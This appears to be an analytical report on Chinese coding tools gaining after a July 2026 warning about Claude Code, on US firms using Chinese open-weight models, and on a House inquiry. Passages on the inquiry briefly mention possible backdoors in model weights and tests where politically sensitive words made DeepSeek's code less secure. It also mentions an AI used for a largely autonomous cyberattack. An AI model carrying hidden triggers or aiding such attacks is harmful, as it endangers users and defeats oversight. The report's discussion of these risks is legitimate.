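In *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, Stan (2026) named ByteDance's Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy and Zhipu's ZCode among the likely winners. In *Claude Code “高危“，谁先兑现订单？* (2026), the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) added Baidu's Comate. All five help programmers write and repair code, but they differ in the models they run and in how easily a Claude Code user can switch to them.

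ZCode resembles Claude Code most closely. According to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Lightweight AI Code Editor Z Code* (2025), the first version, in December 2025, was a desktop editor where developers could run Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Google's Gemini. Zhipu has since added its own agent, designed for its GLM models. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI launches ZCode to challenge Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* describes an agent that edits files, reads the output of commands and tracks changes to the code. Users with an access key can also connect it to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek, according to mcp.directory's *ZCode vs Claude Code*.

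Users who move from Claude Code to ZCode can import plug-ins with one click, according to Huxiu. They have to put a project's standing instructions in a file called AGENTS.md because ZCode doesn't use Claude Code's CLAUDE.md, according to the tutorial site Bitdoze. For most projects, this probably takes a few minutes.

A developer can also keep Claude Code and replace only the model. The software tracker Amplifying notes that Zhipu's subscription, the GLM Coding Plan, works inside Claude Code too. Customers who used it that way had more reason than most to leave Claude Code in July, because the hidden marker's keyword list included "zhipu" and "bigmodel".

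Since version 0.7.1, Qoder has also let users call other companies' models, including Claude, with their own API keys. A programmer could therefore switch from Claude Code to Qoder and still use Claude. One subscription from Alibaba's cloud service covers Qoder, Claude Code and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

Trae used a combination of models in 2025. According to Chen's *ByteDance takes direct aim at Claude Code and Codex at SuperAI Singapore* (2026), a ByteDance manager presented Trae as a rival to the American tools Claude Code and Codex on 10 June, four weeks before the warning. In October ByteDance merged its coding and office agents into one product, according to TechNode's *ByteDance merges TraeWork and TraeCode into unified TRAE platform* (2026).

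CodeBuddy runs Tencent's Hunyuan models, among others. Comate is one of the oldest Chinese coding tools, and its Chinese name, 文心快码, refers to Baidu's Wenxin models. Huxiu describes no special import features for either. Their advantage is their existing large customers, such as China Merchants Bank for CodeBuddy and the carmaker Geely for Comate.

Developers can freely combine tools and models, so a new Qoder user may still be a Claude customer, and a Claude Code user may be paying Zhipu for its model.

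### What analysts expected

On 11 July Chang (2026), in *Beyond Claude Code*, reported for the *South China Morning Post* that analysts expected the warning to speed up a shift towards domestic tools. The lawyer Cai Peng said more Chinese companies would abandon foreign AI tools because they were increasingly worried about security and because China regards technological self-reliance as a strategic necessity. Both are good reasons for a company to change its rules, but they are weaker grounds for predicting what programmers will do when the foreign tool is better and their employer doesn't check. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, makes one of the tools that stood to gain. Stan's article repeats the newspaper's forecast without adding another.

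Huxiu's forecast was more detailed. It expected Qoder to benefit first, because Alibaba's order to its staff would move tens of thousands of developers to it within days. It expected CodeBuddy and Comate to follow, since Tencent and Baidu also have many engineers who can try out their products. Zhipu has no such workforce and would have to win outside customers, and large organisations buy slowly, so Huxiu expected little more than trials of ZCode before October. It also cautioned that companies earn no revenue by moving their own staff to their tools.

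Morgan, a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, made a bolder prediction on 3 July, writing that every mainstream Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code by the following Monday. ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations, found some weeks later that this had not happened.

### The share prices of 8 July

Huxiu reported that Zhipu's shares closed 13% higher in Hong Kong on the day of the warning and Alibaba's closed 12% higher. It treated these rises as a first reaction to the warning, but other market news that day makes this doubtful.

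*Hong Kong Stocks Rebound as Investors Rebalance Portfolios* (Qin, 2026) reports that the Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers large technology companies in Hong Kong, rose 5.0%. It doesn't mention Claude Code. Investors were selling South Korean chip shares and putting some of the money into Chinese internet companies, whose shares had done badly all year. A report that DeepSeek might design its own chip also helped, and an analyst at the bank Nomura thought the market was beginning to appreciate Alibaba's cloud business. Tencent, which makes CodeBuddy, gained 3.8%, less than the index, and Baidu gained 6.3%.

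Zhipu's shares had a separate reason to rise. Early investors in a newly listed company often agree not to sell for some months, and the share price tends to fall when this lock-up ends. Zhipu's lock-up ended that week, freeing shares worth about HK$41 billion. According to Caixin's *Zhipu Shares Jump After Lockup Expiry as Investors Signal Support* (2026), the price rose 13% because most of the large early investors promised to keep their shares.

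The timing also fits poorly with Huxiu's explanation. The warning reached the Chinese press at about two in the afternoon, only two hours before the Hong Kong exchange closes. It may have added to the day's gains in that time, particularly Alibaba's, which was well above the market's. But any lasting effect on Zhipu's share price is hard to find. The shares closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August, according to 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026), about a quarter below their price on the eve of the warning.

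### How much Chinese programmers used these tools before July

According to Tencent's report on its software development in 2025, cited by Huxiu, 90% of the company's engineers used CodeBuddy, AI helped write half of their new code, and they spent 40% less time coding. Baidu attributed 45% of its new code to Comate. Both companies were reporting on their own products. A Tencent engineer who opened CodeBuddy once a week and otherwise used Claude Code may well have counted as a CodeBuddy user.

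Accounts from programmers are very different. ChinAI quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026 and found that they used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Google's Antigravity, and that none used a Chinese coding tool. Wang acknowledged that the sample was probably skewed. Morgan, the Zhihu user, claimed that programmers at the large companies rarely used their employers' own tools.

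On 16 July, eight days after the warning, 雷峰网's *权威报告：阿里AI编程市场份额第一，超第二至第五名总和* (2026) reported that Alibaba held 47.6% of the Chinese market for AI coding, more than the next four companies combined. The figure came from the research firm IDC and covered 2025, so it could not show any effect of the warning.

It also counted only separate payments for coding tools, as 钛媒体's *阿里距离AI Coding两连冠只差5个月* explains. IDC left out tools that companies used internally, tools bundled with cloud services, and access to models through an API. By this definition, the Chinese market was worth just 399 million yuan in 2025, of which Qoder earned about 190 million. Trae may be missing from the top five because free use was not counted. Chinese programmers' spending on Claude through resellers would not have counted either.

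### Figures from July to November 2026

Most of the available user numbers, which look high, are for office agents. These tools write documents and handle spreadsheets, and many can also write code.

| Product | Main purpose | Users | Date | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkBuddy (Tencent) | Office work | 6.58 million a month, on PCs | July | Industry report |
| TRAE Work (ByteDance) | Office work | 1.90 million a month, on PCs | July | Industry report |
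| QoderWork (Alibaba) | Office work | 0.23 million a month, on PCs | July | Industry report |
| ZCode (Zhipu) | Coding | 1 million in total | 11 August | Zhipu |
| WorkBuddy (Tencent) | Office work | over 10 million a day | Early November | Tencent |

The July figures come from 水浑报告番国志's *2026年AI平台发展研究报告* (2026), Zhipu's from 东方财富网's *智谱ZCode用户数官宣达百万，四项新功能上线* (2026) and Tencent's from IT168's *腾讯Q3财报* (2026).

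WorkBuddy has done best of the tools on this list, but its success is poor evidence that the warning had an effect. Tencent launched it in March. According to 钛媒体, it had almost 21 million visits in June, already more than QoderWork and the Chinese version of Trae combined. Most of its users are presumably office workers who had never heard of Claude Code.

ZCode's user count is more relevant, and it reached a million within five weeks of the warning. Zhipu did not say how many of those users were active or how many were in China. It also sells ZCode abroad, where few developers would have acted on advice from a Chinese ministry. Public activity on GitHub, where programmers publish and share code, offers a rough check on the tool's popularity. Amplifying's *ZCode* had attributed 2,119 public contributions there to the tool by 22 November, which put it only tenth among coding agents. Work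 inside Chinese companies would rarely appear on GitHub, though.

Zhipu's revenue is the best series available because it has figures from before and after July. 市值榜's *智谱的增长，下一步看什么？* (2026) puts the annualised revenue of Zhipu's model platform (one month's sales multiplied by twelve) at $250 million at the end of March, $1 billion in July and $1.6 billion at the end of August. 虎嗅网 dates the $1 billion figure to early July, so it probably reflects sales in June, before the warning.

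On that assumption, sales grew by nearly 60% a month from March to June and by about 26% a month from June to August. In dollars, the monthly increase was slightly larger from June to August. Neither calculation shows the sudden jump one would expect if the warning had driven large numbers of Claude users to Zhipu. The figures also cover every use of Zhipu's models, not only coding, and higher prices account for part of the growth.

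There is surprisingly little evidence that Qoder gained, given that forecasters expected it to gain most. Alibaba's revenue from its AI laboratory and applications rose 51% in the September quarter compared with a year earlier, but the division still lost 10.5 billion yuan. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) attributes the revenue growth mainly to demand for agents. *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) covers the same results and mentions a new model and the office agent, but gives no figure for Qoder. Huxiu had recommended watching how much of a tool's suggested code programmers keep and how many programmers stay after switching. None of the three companies with large in-house workforces seems to have published either figure for the months after July.

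There appears to be no public survey comparing the tools Chinese programmers used before and after July. Anecdotes suggest that many kept using Claude, and ByteDance still had to restrict its use in November. A commenter on ChinAI's article had asked acquaintances at Alibaba about the ban. They said they already had access to Claude through an internal cloud platform, but preferred Claude Code on their own machines because it was more convenient. They also thought its model was better than what Qoder offered. This is one person's report of a conversation, but it fits the view among developers that convenience and quality matter more than company policy.

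### How good the Chinese models were

The usual benchmark in July was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source programs. Huxiu compared the scores below.

| Model or tool | Date | Faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder | 2025 | 69.6% |
| ByteDance's Trae, with several models | 2025 | 70.6% |
| Tencent's Hy3 | April 2026 | 74.4% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 87.6% |

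Hy3 failed on about 26% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 on about 12%, so a programmer relying on Hy3 would have had to step in about twice as often. Huxiu's figures include no Claude score from 2025, so they can't support its conclusion that the gap was narrowing. Hy3 may not have been the best Chinese model for code, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 by July.

Huxiu suggested that switching would be worthwhile for companies once programmers kept a Chinese tool's code 85% to 90% as often as Claude Code's. Hy3's benchmark score is 85% of Claude's, but that doesn't show it meets this threshold, because programmers may reject code that passes a test, for example if it is hard to maintain.

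Qian, the researcher who studied the resellers, said in an interview for *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and that the gap was obvious in coding. That lag would make a Chinese tool in July about as good as the American tools of the previous autumn or winter, which many programmers had been happy to pay for.

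Chinese models improved quickly after that. Zhipu reported that, after more reinforcement learning on long tasks, GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more coding tasks from start to finish than GLM-5.2, which has the same architecture and size (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). By November Zhipu had moved ZCode to GLM-5.4. Tencent's Hy4, released on 4 November and available in CodeBuddy, ranked first among both Chinese models and open models worldwide on Agent Arena, a comparison of AI agents.

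Tencent would surely have mentioned ranking first overall, so at least one closed model, probably American, must have ranked higher. Zhipu's 50% improvement is over its own earlier model, so it doesn't show how far Zhipu was from Claude or GPT, which were improving too. American models very probably still led in coding at the end of 2026, but these results don't show whether their lead was larger or smaller than in July.

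### Other reasons for the growth

Anthropic had been pushing Chinese users away for almost a year. *China's AI Ban by Claude* (Jin Daily AI Trivia, 2025), a blog post, reports that Claude disappeared from ByteDance's and Tencent's coding tools after the ownership rule of September 2025. Zhipu responded with a migration offer that required customers to change only one address. The blog is a weak source, but its account fits Anthropic's rules. Anthropic then closed users' accounts in late June 2026. A programmer in Shenzhen who lost a Claude account on 28 June and installed ZCode on 9 July would appear in the statistics as a gain after the warning, even though Anthropic's closure of the account had caused the switch.

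Better models attracted customers without the ministry's help. In *ZCode vs Claude Code*, a comparison on the blog of the software company Composio, Joshi (2026) attributed the interest in Zhipu to its GLM-5.2 model. The comparison appeared on 8 July, the day of the warning, and by then GLM-5.2 had been drawing users since its release on 13 June.

The effect of price is unclear. The Decoder said ZCode costs a fraction of what Claude Code does, but the top tier of Zhipu's plan costs $160 a month, and Joshi was paying $200 for Claude. Many Chinese users also bought Claude cheaply from resellers, so a Chinese tool may not have saved them much. Chinese prices were also rising. Zhipu's average API price roughly doubled between January and August, and Alibaba ended Qoder's long free offer in May. Chinese tools kept gaining customers anyway, which suggests that quality or reliable access mattered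 more to those customers than price.

The affair itself most plausibly helped Chinese tools through employers' orders. Soon after Alibaba's order, its affiliate Ant sent staff a similar notice, according to 钛媒体. But Alibaba acted before the NVDB issued the government's warning, so the warning cannot have caused Alibaba's order. The warning may have encouraged more cautious employers, especially state-owned ones, to issue similar orders quietly. If so, the gain would appear in contracts with banks and public bodies, but the companies have not published enough about those contracts to tell.

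## Why American companies use Chinese models

Some American companies have been moving work from Claude to Chinese models. The startup Lindy replaced Anthropic's models entirely with DeepSeek's V4, according to 中财网's *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site. Most companies use different models for different tasks rather than switching entirely.

American companies that use Chinese models usually cite price. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). He explained that Qwen is fast and cheap.

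### What the models cost

AI companies charge by the million tokens, and output (the text the model produces) costs more than input (the text a customer sends). Codersera, a developer guide site, put the per-token price of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at roughly one fifth that of Claude Opus 4.7. Both models came out in spring 2026.

Suppose a travel company handles 80,000 support conversations a day, roughly the volume of Airbnb's assistant. Each conversation uses 6,000 tokens of input, including the company's rules, the booking and the customer's messages, and 500 tokens of output. Over 30 days, that is 14.4 billion tokens of input and 1.2 billion of output. The dollar prices in this example are assumed; only the five-to-one ratio comes from Codersera.

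| | American model | Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million input tokens | $5 | $1 |
| Price per million output tokens | $25 | $5 |
| Input for the month | $72,000 | $14,400 |
| Output for the month | $30,000 | $6,000 |
| **Monthly bill** | **$102,000** | **$20,400** |

The company would save almost $1 million a year. Airbnb would hardly notice that amount, but a startup might not survive without it.

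The comparison favors the Chinese model, though, because it uses Opus 4.7, which was one of Anthropic's most capable models. Few companies need a model that capable to explain a refund policy. A smaller American model would cost less, so switching from it to a Chinese one would save less or nothing.

The newest Chinese models are also less of a bargain. Kimi K3, released in July, costs $0.30 per million tokens for input that Moonshot's servers have recently processed and apparently $3.00 for new input, according to Valletta Software's *Kimi K3 vs Claude Fable 5*. At $3.00, the travel company's input alone would cost $43,200 a month. But the company's rules are the same in every request, so they can be billed at the lower price. If they make up 4,000 of the 6,000 tokens in each request, the input bill falls to $17,280. American providers give similar discounts for repeated text, so the discount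 doesn't favour Chinese models.

### How self-hosting changes the sum

A company that self-hosts pays for machines instead of tokens, whether the machines are busy or idle. Self-hosting a large model can therefore be a bad deal. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, released with open weights in August, has 2.4 trillion parameters. NVIDIA's deployment guide, *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, uses 16 NVIDIA GB300 processors for a single copy. If each processor rents for $5 an hour (another assumption), the copy costs $57,600 a month, excluding the staff to maintain it.

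That is nearly three times the Chinese bill in the table. But if the number of conversations tripled, the token bill would rise to $61,200, while the rent would stay at $57,600 as long as one copy could handle the traffic. Self-hosting a large model therefore suits companies with a lot of steady work.

The design of these models makes the problem worse for small users. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) describes a model whose specialised layers each contain 512 parts called experts. Each of these layers uses only ten experts for any given token, so about 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters are active at a time, but all of them have to be in memory. This makes the model expensive to keep ready but fairly cheap to run. An operator can spread the fixed cost over thousands of customers, which a single company can't do.

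For this reason, many companies will do better with a cloud host. The makers of vLLM, a program for running models, mention a comparison of 12 providers that all served the same Qwen 3.5 model. These hosts compete on speed and price. Nobody can legally undercut Anthropic by setting up a rival service for Claude.

A company that can manage with a small model can self-host very cheaply, and further training often makes a small model good enough. The AI Bench (2026) recommends a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6 for coding on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a well-equipped desktop computer can hold. Kimi K2.6, by comparison, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed.

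### Training, location and a fixed version

A general model is good at thousands of things that a given company never asks for. A company that has the weights of a smaller model can train it further on the company's own requests until it does the few tasks they require well. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, a paper of September 2026, describes a platform that serves more than 200 internal applications. The platform's operators studied where their self-hosted model failed and trained it on those kinds of request. The retrained model did better than a much larger one at following instructions, using software functions and handling internal tasks, and took over half of the platform's traffic at lower cost.

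DoorDash reached a similar result with restaurant and food data, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies. Its further-trained models matched the quality of leading models at 10% of the running cost. The case study doesn't name the models DoorDash started from, so it is evidence for further training in general, not Chinese models in particular.

Open weights also let a company choose who hosts the model. Even the House chairmen acknowledged in their July letter to DoorDash that this may reduce some risks to data and some dependence on suppliers (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026).

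Companies that depend on a supplier's models can lose access to them. OpenAI decided to cut off the coding tool Cursor from its models after the rocket company SpaceX bought Cursor's maker, according to iTnews' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for Cursor*. Anthropic's customers had faced the same problem in June, when it switched off its newest models. Nobody can withdraw model weights that a company has already downloaded, and a supplier's updates don't change them, so a company that has spent months testing a model can keep using the exact version it tested.

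This protection covers only the version the company already has. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. The committees also argue that state support and heavy losses keep Chinese prices low. If prices rise, a company can keep using its old weights at the old cost, but they will gradually fall behind newer models.

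### American open-weight models

A company could get all of these advantages from an American open-weight model if a good enough one existed. Meta, Google and OpenAI had all released open weights before 2026. The most ambitious American release of that summer was Inkling, from the startup Thinking Machines Lab. *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (Dubach, 2026) gives its size as 975 billion parameters, with 41 billion active for each token. Kimi K3 is almost three times as large. Inkling was also partly trained on Kimi's output, so it was not wholly independent of Chinese work.

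Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking the House committees reviewed. The committees concluded that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on both price and performance. They had a reason to stress this because they were proposing an American open-weight programme, but the ranking supports the performance part of their conclusion.

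The best closed American models were still ahead of the Chinese ones. According to Dubach, Moonshot acknowledged at K3's launch that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. An American company with a hard problem and enough money therefore had little reason to choose a Chinese model for quality alone.

A model ranked tenth may do easy work, such as summarising phone calls, perfectly well, so the ranking better explains why companies choose Chinese models for coding than why they choose them for customer support. Habit and timing probably matter too. A company with a working system needs a reason to replace it, and Airbnb was already relying on Qwen nine months before Inkling came out.

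### How widely American companies use them

Three figures come up again and again in the American debate, and none of them measures use across American businesses as a whole.

| Figure | What it is supposed to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Chinese share of downloads from Hugging Face over a year | Covers the whole world and counts downloads, not use |
| About 1% in late 2024, about 30% by the end of 2025 | Chinese share of global AI workloads | Covers the whole world, with no stated method |
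| "Nearly 80%" | US startups that build on Chinese models | Implausibly high for startups in general |

The download figure is the best documented. Bot Mutiny found it in the November report, but 中财网 had already printed the same number in July, so it probably describes an earlier period than the report's date suggests. Downloads are also a poor measure of usage. One company may download a model once and use it to serve a million customers, while another's servers may download it again at every restart. Businesses that use only Claude or GPT don't appear in the figure because those models can't be downloaded.

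The chairmen cited the rise from 1% to 30% when they opened their inquiry. ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* (2026) points out that their letters did not specify how workloads were measured. The numbers may come from a routing platform such as OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many models and can count the tokens. Such a count would measure real use, which downloads don't. But the customers of routing platforms are largely developers who shop around for the best price. The count would leave out a bank that has a direct contract with OpenAI, for example, so it would overstate the Chinese share.

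A letter published by Senator Cotton's office attributes the 80% figure to "one report". Taken literally, the figure would mean that four out of five American startups use Chinese models, though many simply pay for ChatGPT or Claude. It would be much more plausible as a share of the startups that use open-weight models.

Chinese models appear to be very common among American developers who use open-weight models, but their share of all AI use in American business is unknown and probably much smaller.

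Better figures would be hard to collect. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer, according to *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Their use of Chinese models therefore does not appear in trade statistics or in a Chinese company's accounts. Outsiders also cannot see which models a company runs on private servers.

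Once somebody has adapted and renamed a model, its users may not know where it came from. For example, a law firm's contract-review tool may run on a version of Qwen that the tool's supplier bought from the company that adapted it. A firm that didn't know this would honestly answer "no" in a survey about whether it used Chinese AI. ComplexDiscovery advises legal departments to ask each supplier for the name, version and developer of the base model, but that works only if the supplier knows and is willing to answer.

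### Airbnb: customer support

Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US-based servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Another, which Airbnb has trained further, summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

News reports describe the 80,000 differently. Bot Mutiny calls them interactions, IANS calls them exchanges, and *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) calls them conversations. The difference matters for the cost, because one conversation about a lost key may include ten exchanges.

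A cheap model suits summaries because the summaries are numerous, they all follow the same pattern, and a support agent who reads a bad one can go back to the original. The assistant is riskier because its mistakes go straight to customers.

### Anysphere: a product built on Kimi

On 19 March 2026, Anysphere released Composer 2, the flagship coding model in Cursor. Anysphere built it by further training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, on code, according to Composer 2's technical report. The committees say the public learned of the model's Chinese origin only after an outside developer identified it.

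Airbnb uses Qwen to run its own business, whereas Anysphere sells its adapted model to other companies, whose programmers use it on their own code. Those companies are indirectly using Chinese technology, whether or not they chose to, and the name Composer doesn't indicate that the model is based on a Chinese one. DoorDash, for example, tested the later Composer 2.5 as part of its system for checking code.

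It is less clear where Composer 2 runs than it is in Airbnb's case. The statement that they never paid a Chinese developer covers only Airbnb and DoorDash, so Anysphere may have had a commercial arrangement with Moonshot.

Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Constantin stresses that the company had made no decision and set no timetable. SpaceX had completed its purchase of Anysphere in August, at an implied value of $60 billion. Anysphere's Cursor was also losing OpenAI's models, so dropping Chinese ones would further narrow its choice of suppliers.

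### DoorDash: checking code

DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 in a system that reviews changes to its software before they go live. DoorDash's engineers say a "scout" model flags anything suspicious in a change, then a "reviewer" model investigates the most promising suspicions and discards those that prove unfounded. In July, co-founder Andy Fang wrote that Kimi does the lower-level work and Claude Fable 5 does the harder part.

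DoorDash compared combinations of models by running them on 105 past changes whose faults it had already established. It measured recall, the share of real faults that a combination found, and precision, the share of its reports that were correct. Both measures give more weight to serious faults.

| Scout | Reviewer | Recall | Precision | Cost per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 65.2% | 89.2% | $3.81 |
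| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.6% | 87.0% | $3.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.8% | 82.3% | $2.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% | 80.8% | $5.06 |

As DoorDash announced, Kimi with Fable 5 beat its previous all-Claude system at lower cost. But the saving was only ten cents per change, and the improvement probably came more from Fable 5 than from Kimi. DoorDash did not publish a result for Sonnet 4.6 with Fable 5, which would have shown whether that was the case.

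Kimi's contribution is clearer in the combinations that used Opus 4.8 as the reviewer. Replacing Sonnet 4.6 with Kimi cut the cost by 40% but also lowered recall and precision. The version with Kimi still found more of the 40 most serious faults, 29 compared with 25 for Sonnet 4.6. Kimi also did better than the newer Sonnet 5, for less than half the cost. Kimi was good enough to make the trade worth considering, which is a more modest claim than the one in DoorDash's announcement.

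The American hosting company Fireworks AI advertises a similar approach. It claims that using open models for routine steps and Claude Opus 5.5 for the rest lowers the cost of a session by 57%. Fireworks sells this service, so the figure is probably close to the best case.

DoorDash very likely runs Kimi on its own or rented machines, or through a host outside China. It had paid no Chinese developer, which rules out ordinary paid use of Moonshot's API. One of DoorDash's teams is also responsible for running open-weight models, according to its job advertisement *Software Engineer, Machine Learning Infrastructure*.

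DoorDash uses Chinese models for more than code review. It told the committees that it had put 25 Chinese model families to real use, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on computing for each. The total could be as little as $125,000. One of these models is part of a larger system and could take up to six months to replace. DoorDash said it could replace most of the others almost immediately.

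## The House inquiry from April to August 2026

Two Republican House chairmen, John Moolenaar of Michigan and Andrew Garbarino of New York, sent three letters in 2026. Moolenaar leads the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Garbarino leads the Committee on Homeland Security. Much of the public information about how Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash use Chinese models exists because the two chairmen asked for it.

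| | Anysphere | Airbnb | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of letter | 29 April | 29 April | 31 July |
| Model in question | Kimi K2.5, the base of Composer 2 | Qwen, in customer service | Kimi K2.6, in code review |
| Numbered requests | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Documents due | 13 May | 13 May | 14 August |
| Briefing due | 20 May | 20 May | 21 August |

### How it began

The chairmen had been pressing the government about Chinese technology for months. In December 2025 they and other Republicans urged the Department of War to put DeepSeek and 16 other firms on its list of Chinese military companies. The House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing that month, after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its AI for a largely autonomous cyberattack. Another hearing, on Chinese AI and robotics, followed in March 2026. The April letters went instead to American companies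 that use Chinese models.

The timing of the letters is probably explained by the White House memorandum on distillation, issued six days earlier, and Anysphere's release of its coding model Composer 2 on 19 March. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had praised Qwen as "fast and cheap" the previous October, too early for that remark alone to explain the timing.

The two House committees described that release in their letter to Anysphere. Anysphere had advertised top-level coding ability at roughly a tenth of the running cost of leading American models, but didn't name the base model. Within hours, an outside developer traced it to Kimi K2.5 from an internal label in Cursor's network traffic, and Anysphere's co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss". The case was useful to the chairmen because Anthropic had already accused Kimi's maker, Moonshot, of distillation.

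Jones (2026), in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, broke the news for Semafor on the day of the letters.

### What the April letters asked and alleged

The chairmen told Anysphere that Chinese laboratories were copying the abilities of American models without the safeguards and then publishing the weights, which nobody can withdraw, and that American companies were building products on the resulting models. They were particularly worried about Cursor because it had more than a million daily users and over half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it. They also noted that Anysphere's public documents showed no sign of FedRAMP authorisation, the federal security approval for cloud services, and asked whether people were using Cursor on government or defence code anyway.

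They requested, among other things:

- records of any dealings with Chinese companies, or with firms that Chinese companies own or fund
- the alternatives to Kimi that Anysphere had considered, and its internal messages about whether and when to tell customers where the model came from
- the path that users' code takes, with the home country and server location of every company that handles it
- any security tests of the Chinese models, or the reasons for not testing them
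- the steps Anysphere had taken to tell customers, in real time, which country's model was processing their data

One request named the American hosting company Fireworks AI as a possible intermediary between Anysphere and Moonshot, so the chairmen seem to have realised from the start that the code might be going to an American host.

In their more general letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) named three categories of risk.

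The chairmen's first concern was censorship. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values", and the chairmen feared that American developers were unknowingly passing on Beijing's information controls. This could conceivably affect a travel company, for example if a guest asks its assistant about Taiwan, but a model would find little to censor in most questions about refunds and lost keys.

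The second was weak security. The chairmen cited tests in which DeepSeek models complied with most or all harmful requests, and one in which politically sensitive words made the code DeepSeek wrote less secure. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen, but the chairmen argued that Alibaba is subject to the same ideological rules and that Qwen must therefore have "identical structural vulnerabilities". This doesn't follow, because a legal duty to censor is weak evidence of how well a company has trained its model to refuse requests for malicious software. The only way to find out is to test Qwen.

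The third was that data could reach China, where a 2017 law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. The letter limited this risk to companies that reach a model through a remote API, and Airbnb was asked whether it did so, hosted Qwen itself or used another provider. Moolenaar omitted that condition from his statement, which the House Select Committee on China published the same day, and spoke as if Chinese companies were already collecting data from both firms.

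The chairmen also asked Airbnb whether anyone had checked Qwen's weights for backdoors. If nobody had, they wanted any internal messages about the decision not to check. They also asked how much customer data Chinese models had processed, broken down by model, type of data and month.

### The companies' first answers

Neither company initially responded to reporters, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Chesky first replied publicly in interviews with Bloomberg that appeared on 20 May, the deadline for Airbnb's briefing. Lung reported in *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models* that Chesky denied being a customer of Alibaba or giving data to any Chinese company. Chesky also said that an open-source model "does not have access to data" and that Airbnb was cooperating with the committees.

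If Airbnb's models run on American servers, as the company says, Chesky was right that Alibaba receives nothing. But the phrase about access is too strong, since the model does process guests' messages. His reply also addressed only the third risk the chairmen raised, leaving out censorship and weak security.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended open models the same week. He argued that their origin should matter less if the licence is right, because a community looks after open-source software and would notice if something were wrong. This argument applies better to ordinary source code, which programmers can read line by line, than to billions of numerical weights. Outsiders can test how a model behaves, but they can't inspect its weights for hidden behaviour as they would inspect code. Google also offers Chinese models through its cloud service, so it has a commercial interest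 in the question.

### What CNBC reported in July

CNBC's story in the week of the NVDB notice made the inquiry much better known but gave some readers the impression that it was new. Engadget's *CNBC* (2026), published on 8 July, reported that the US was "gearing up to probe" companies' use of Chinese models. By then, both April deadlines had been over for seven weeks. At a public hearing in early June, the chair of a Homeland Security subcommittee had referred to the joint investigation as already open, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*.

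CNBC itself gave the April date, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. CNBC newly reported that lawmakers were considering ways to limit the use of Chinese models, and it included new comments from several of the people and organisations involved. It apparently reported no new letter, bill or finding by the committees.

Garbarino called it "highly alarming" that a Chinese open-weight model had reportedly matched leading American systems at finding software vulnerabilities. Andy Ogles, who chairs the subcommittee on cybersecurity, warned that without American action Chinese models could become the default foundation of the world's digital economy. An unnamed State Department spokesperson said that American companies' use of Chinese models "raises serious concerns" and that the models promote Beijing's narratives.

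The Chinese embassy in London rejected this. Its spokesperson opposed "baseless allegations and malicious smears" and described China's AI industry as one of "self-reliance", according to The Next Web's *China and the US are now warning against each other's AI*.

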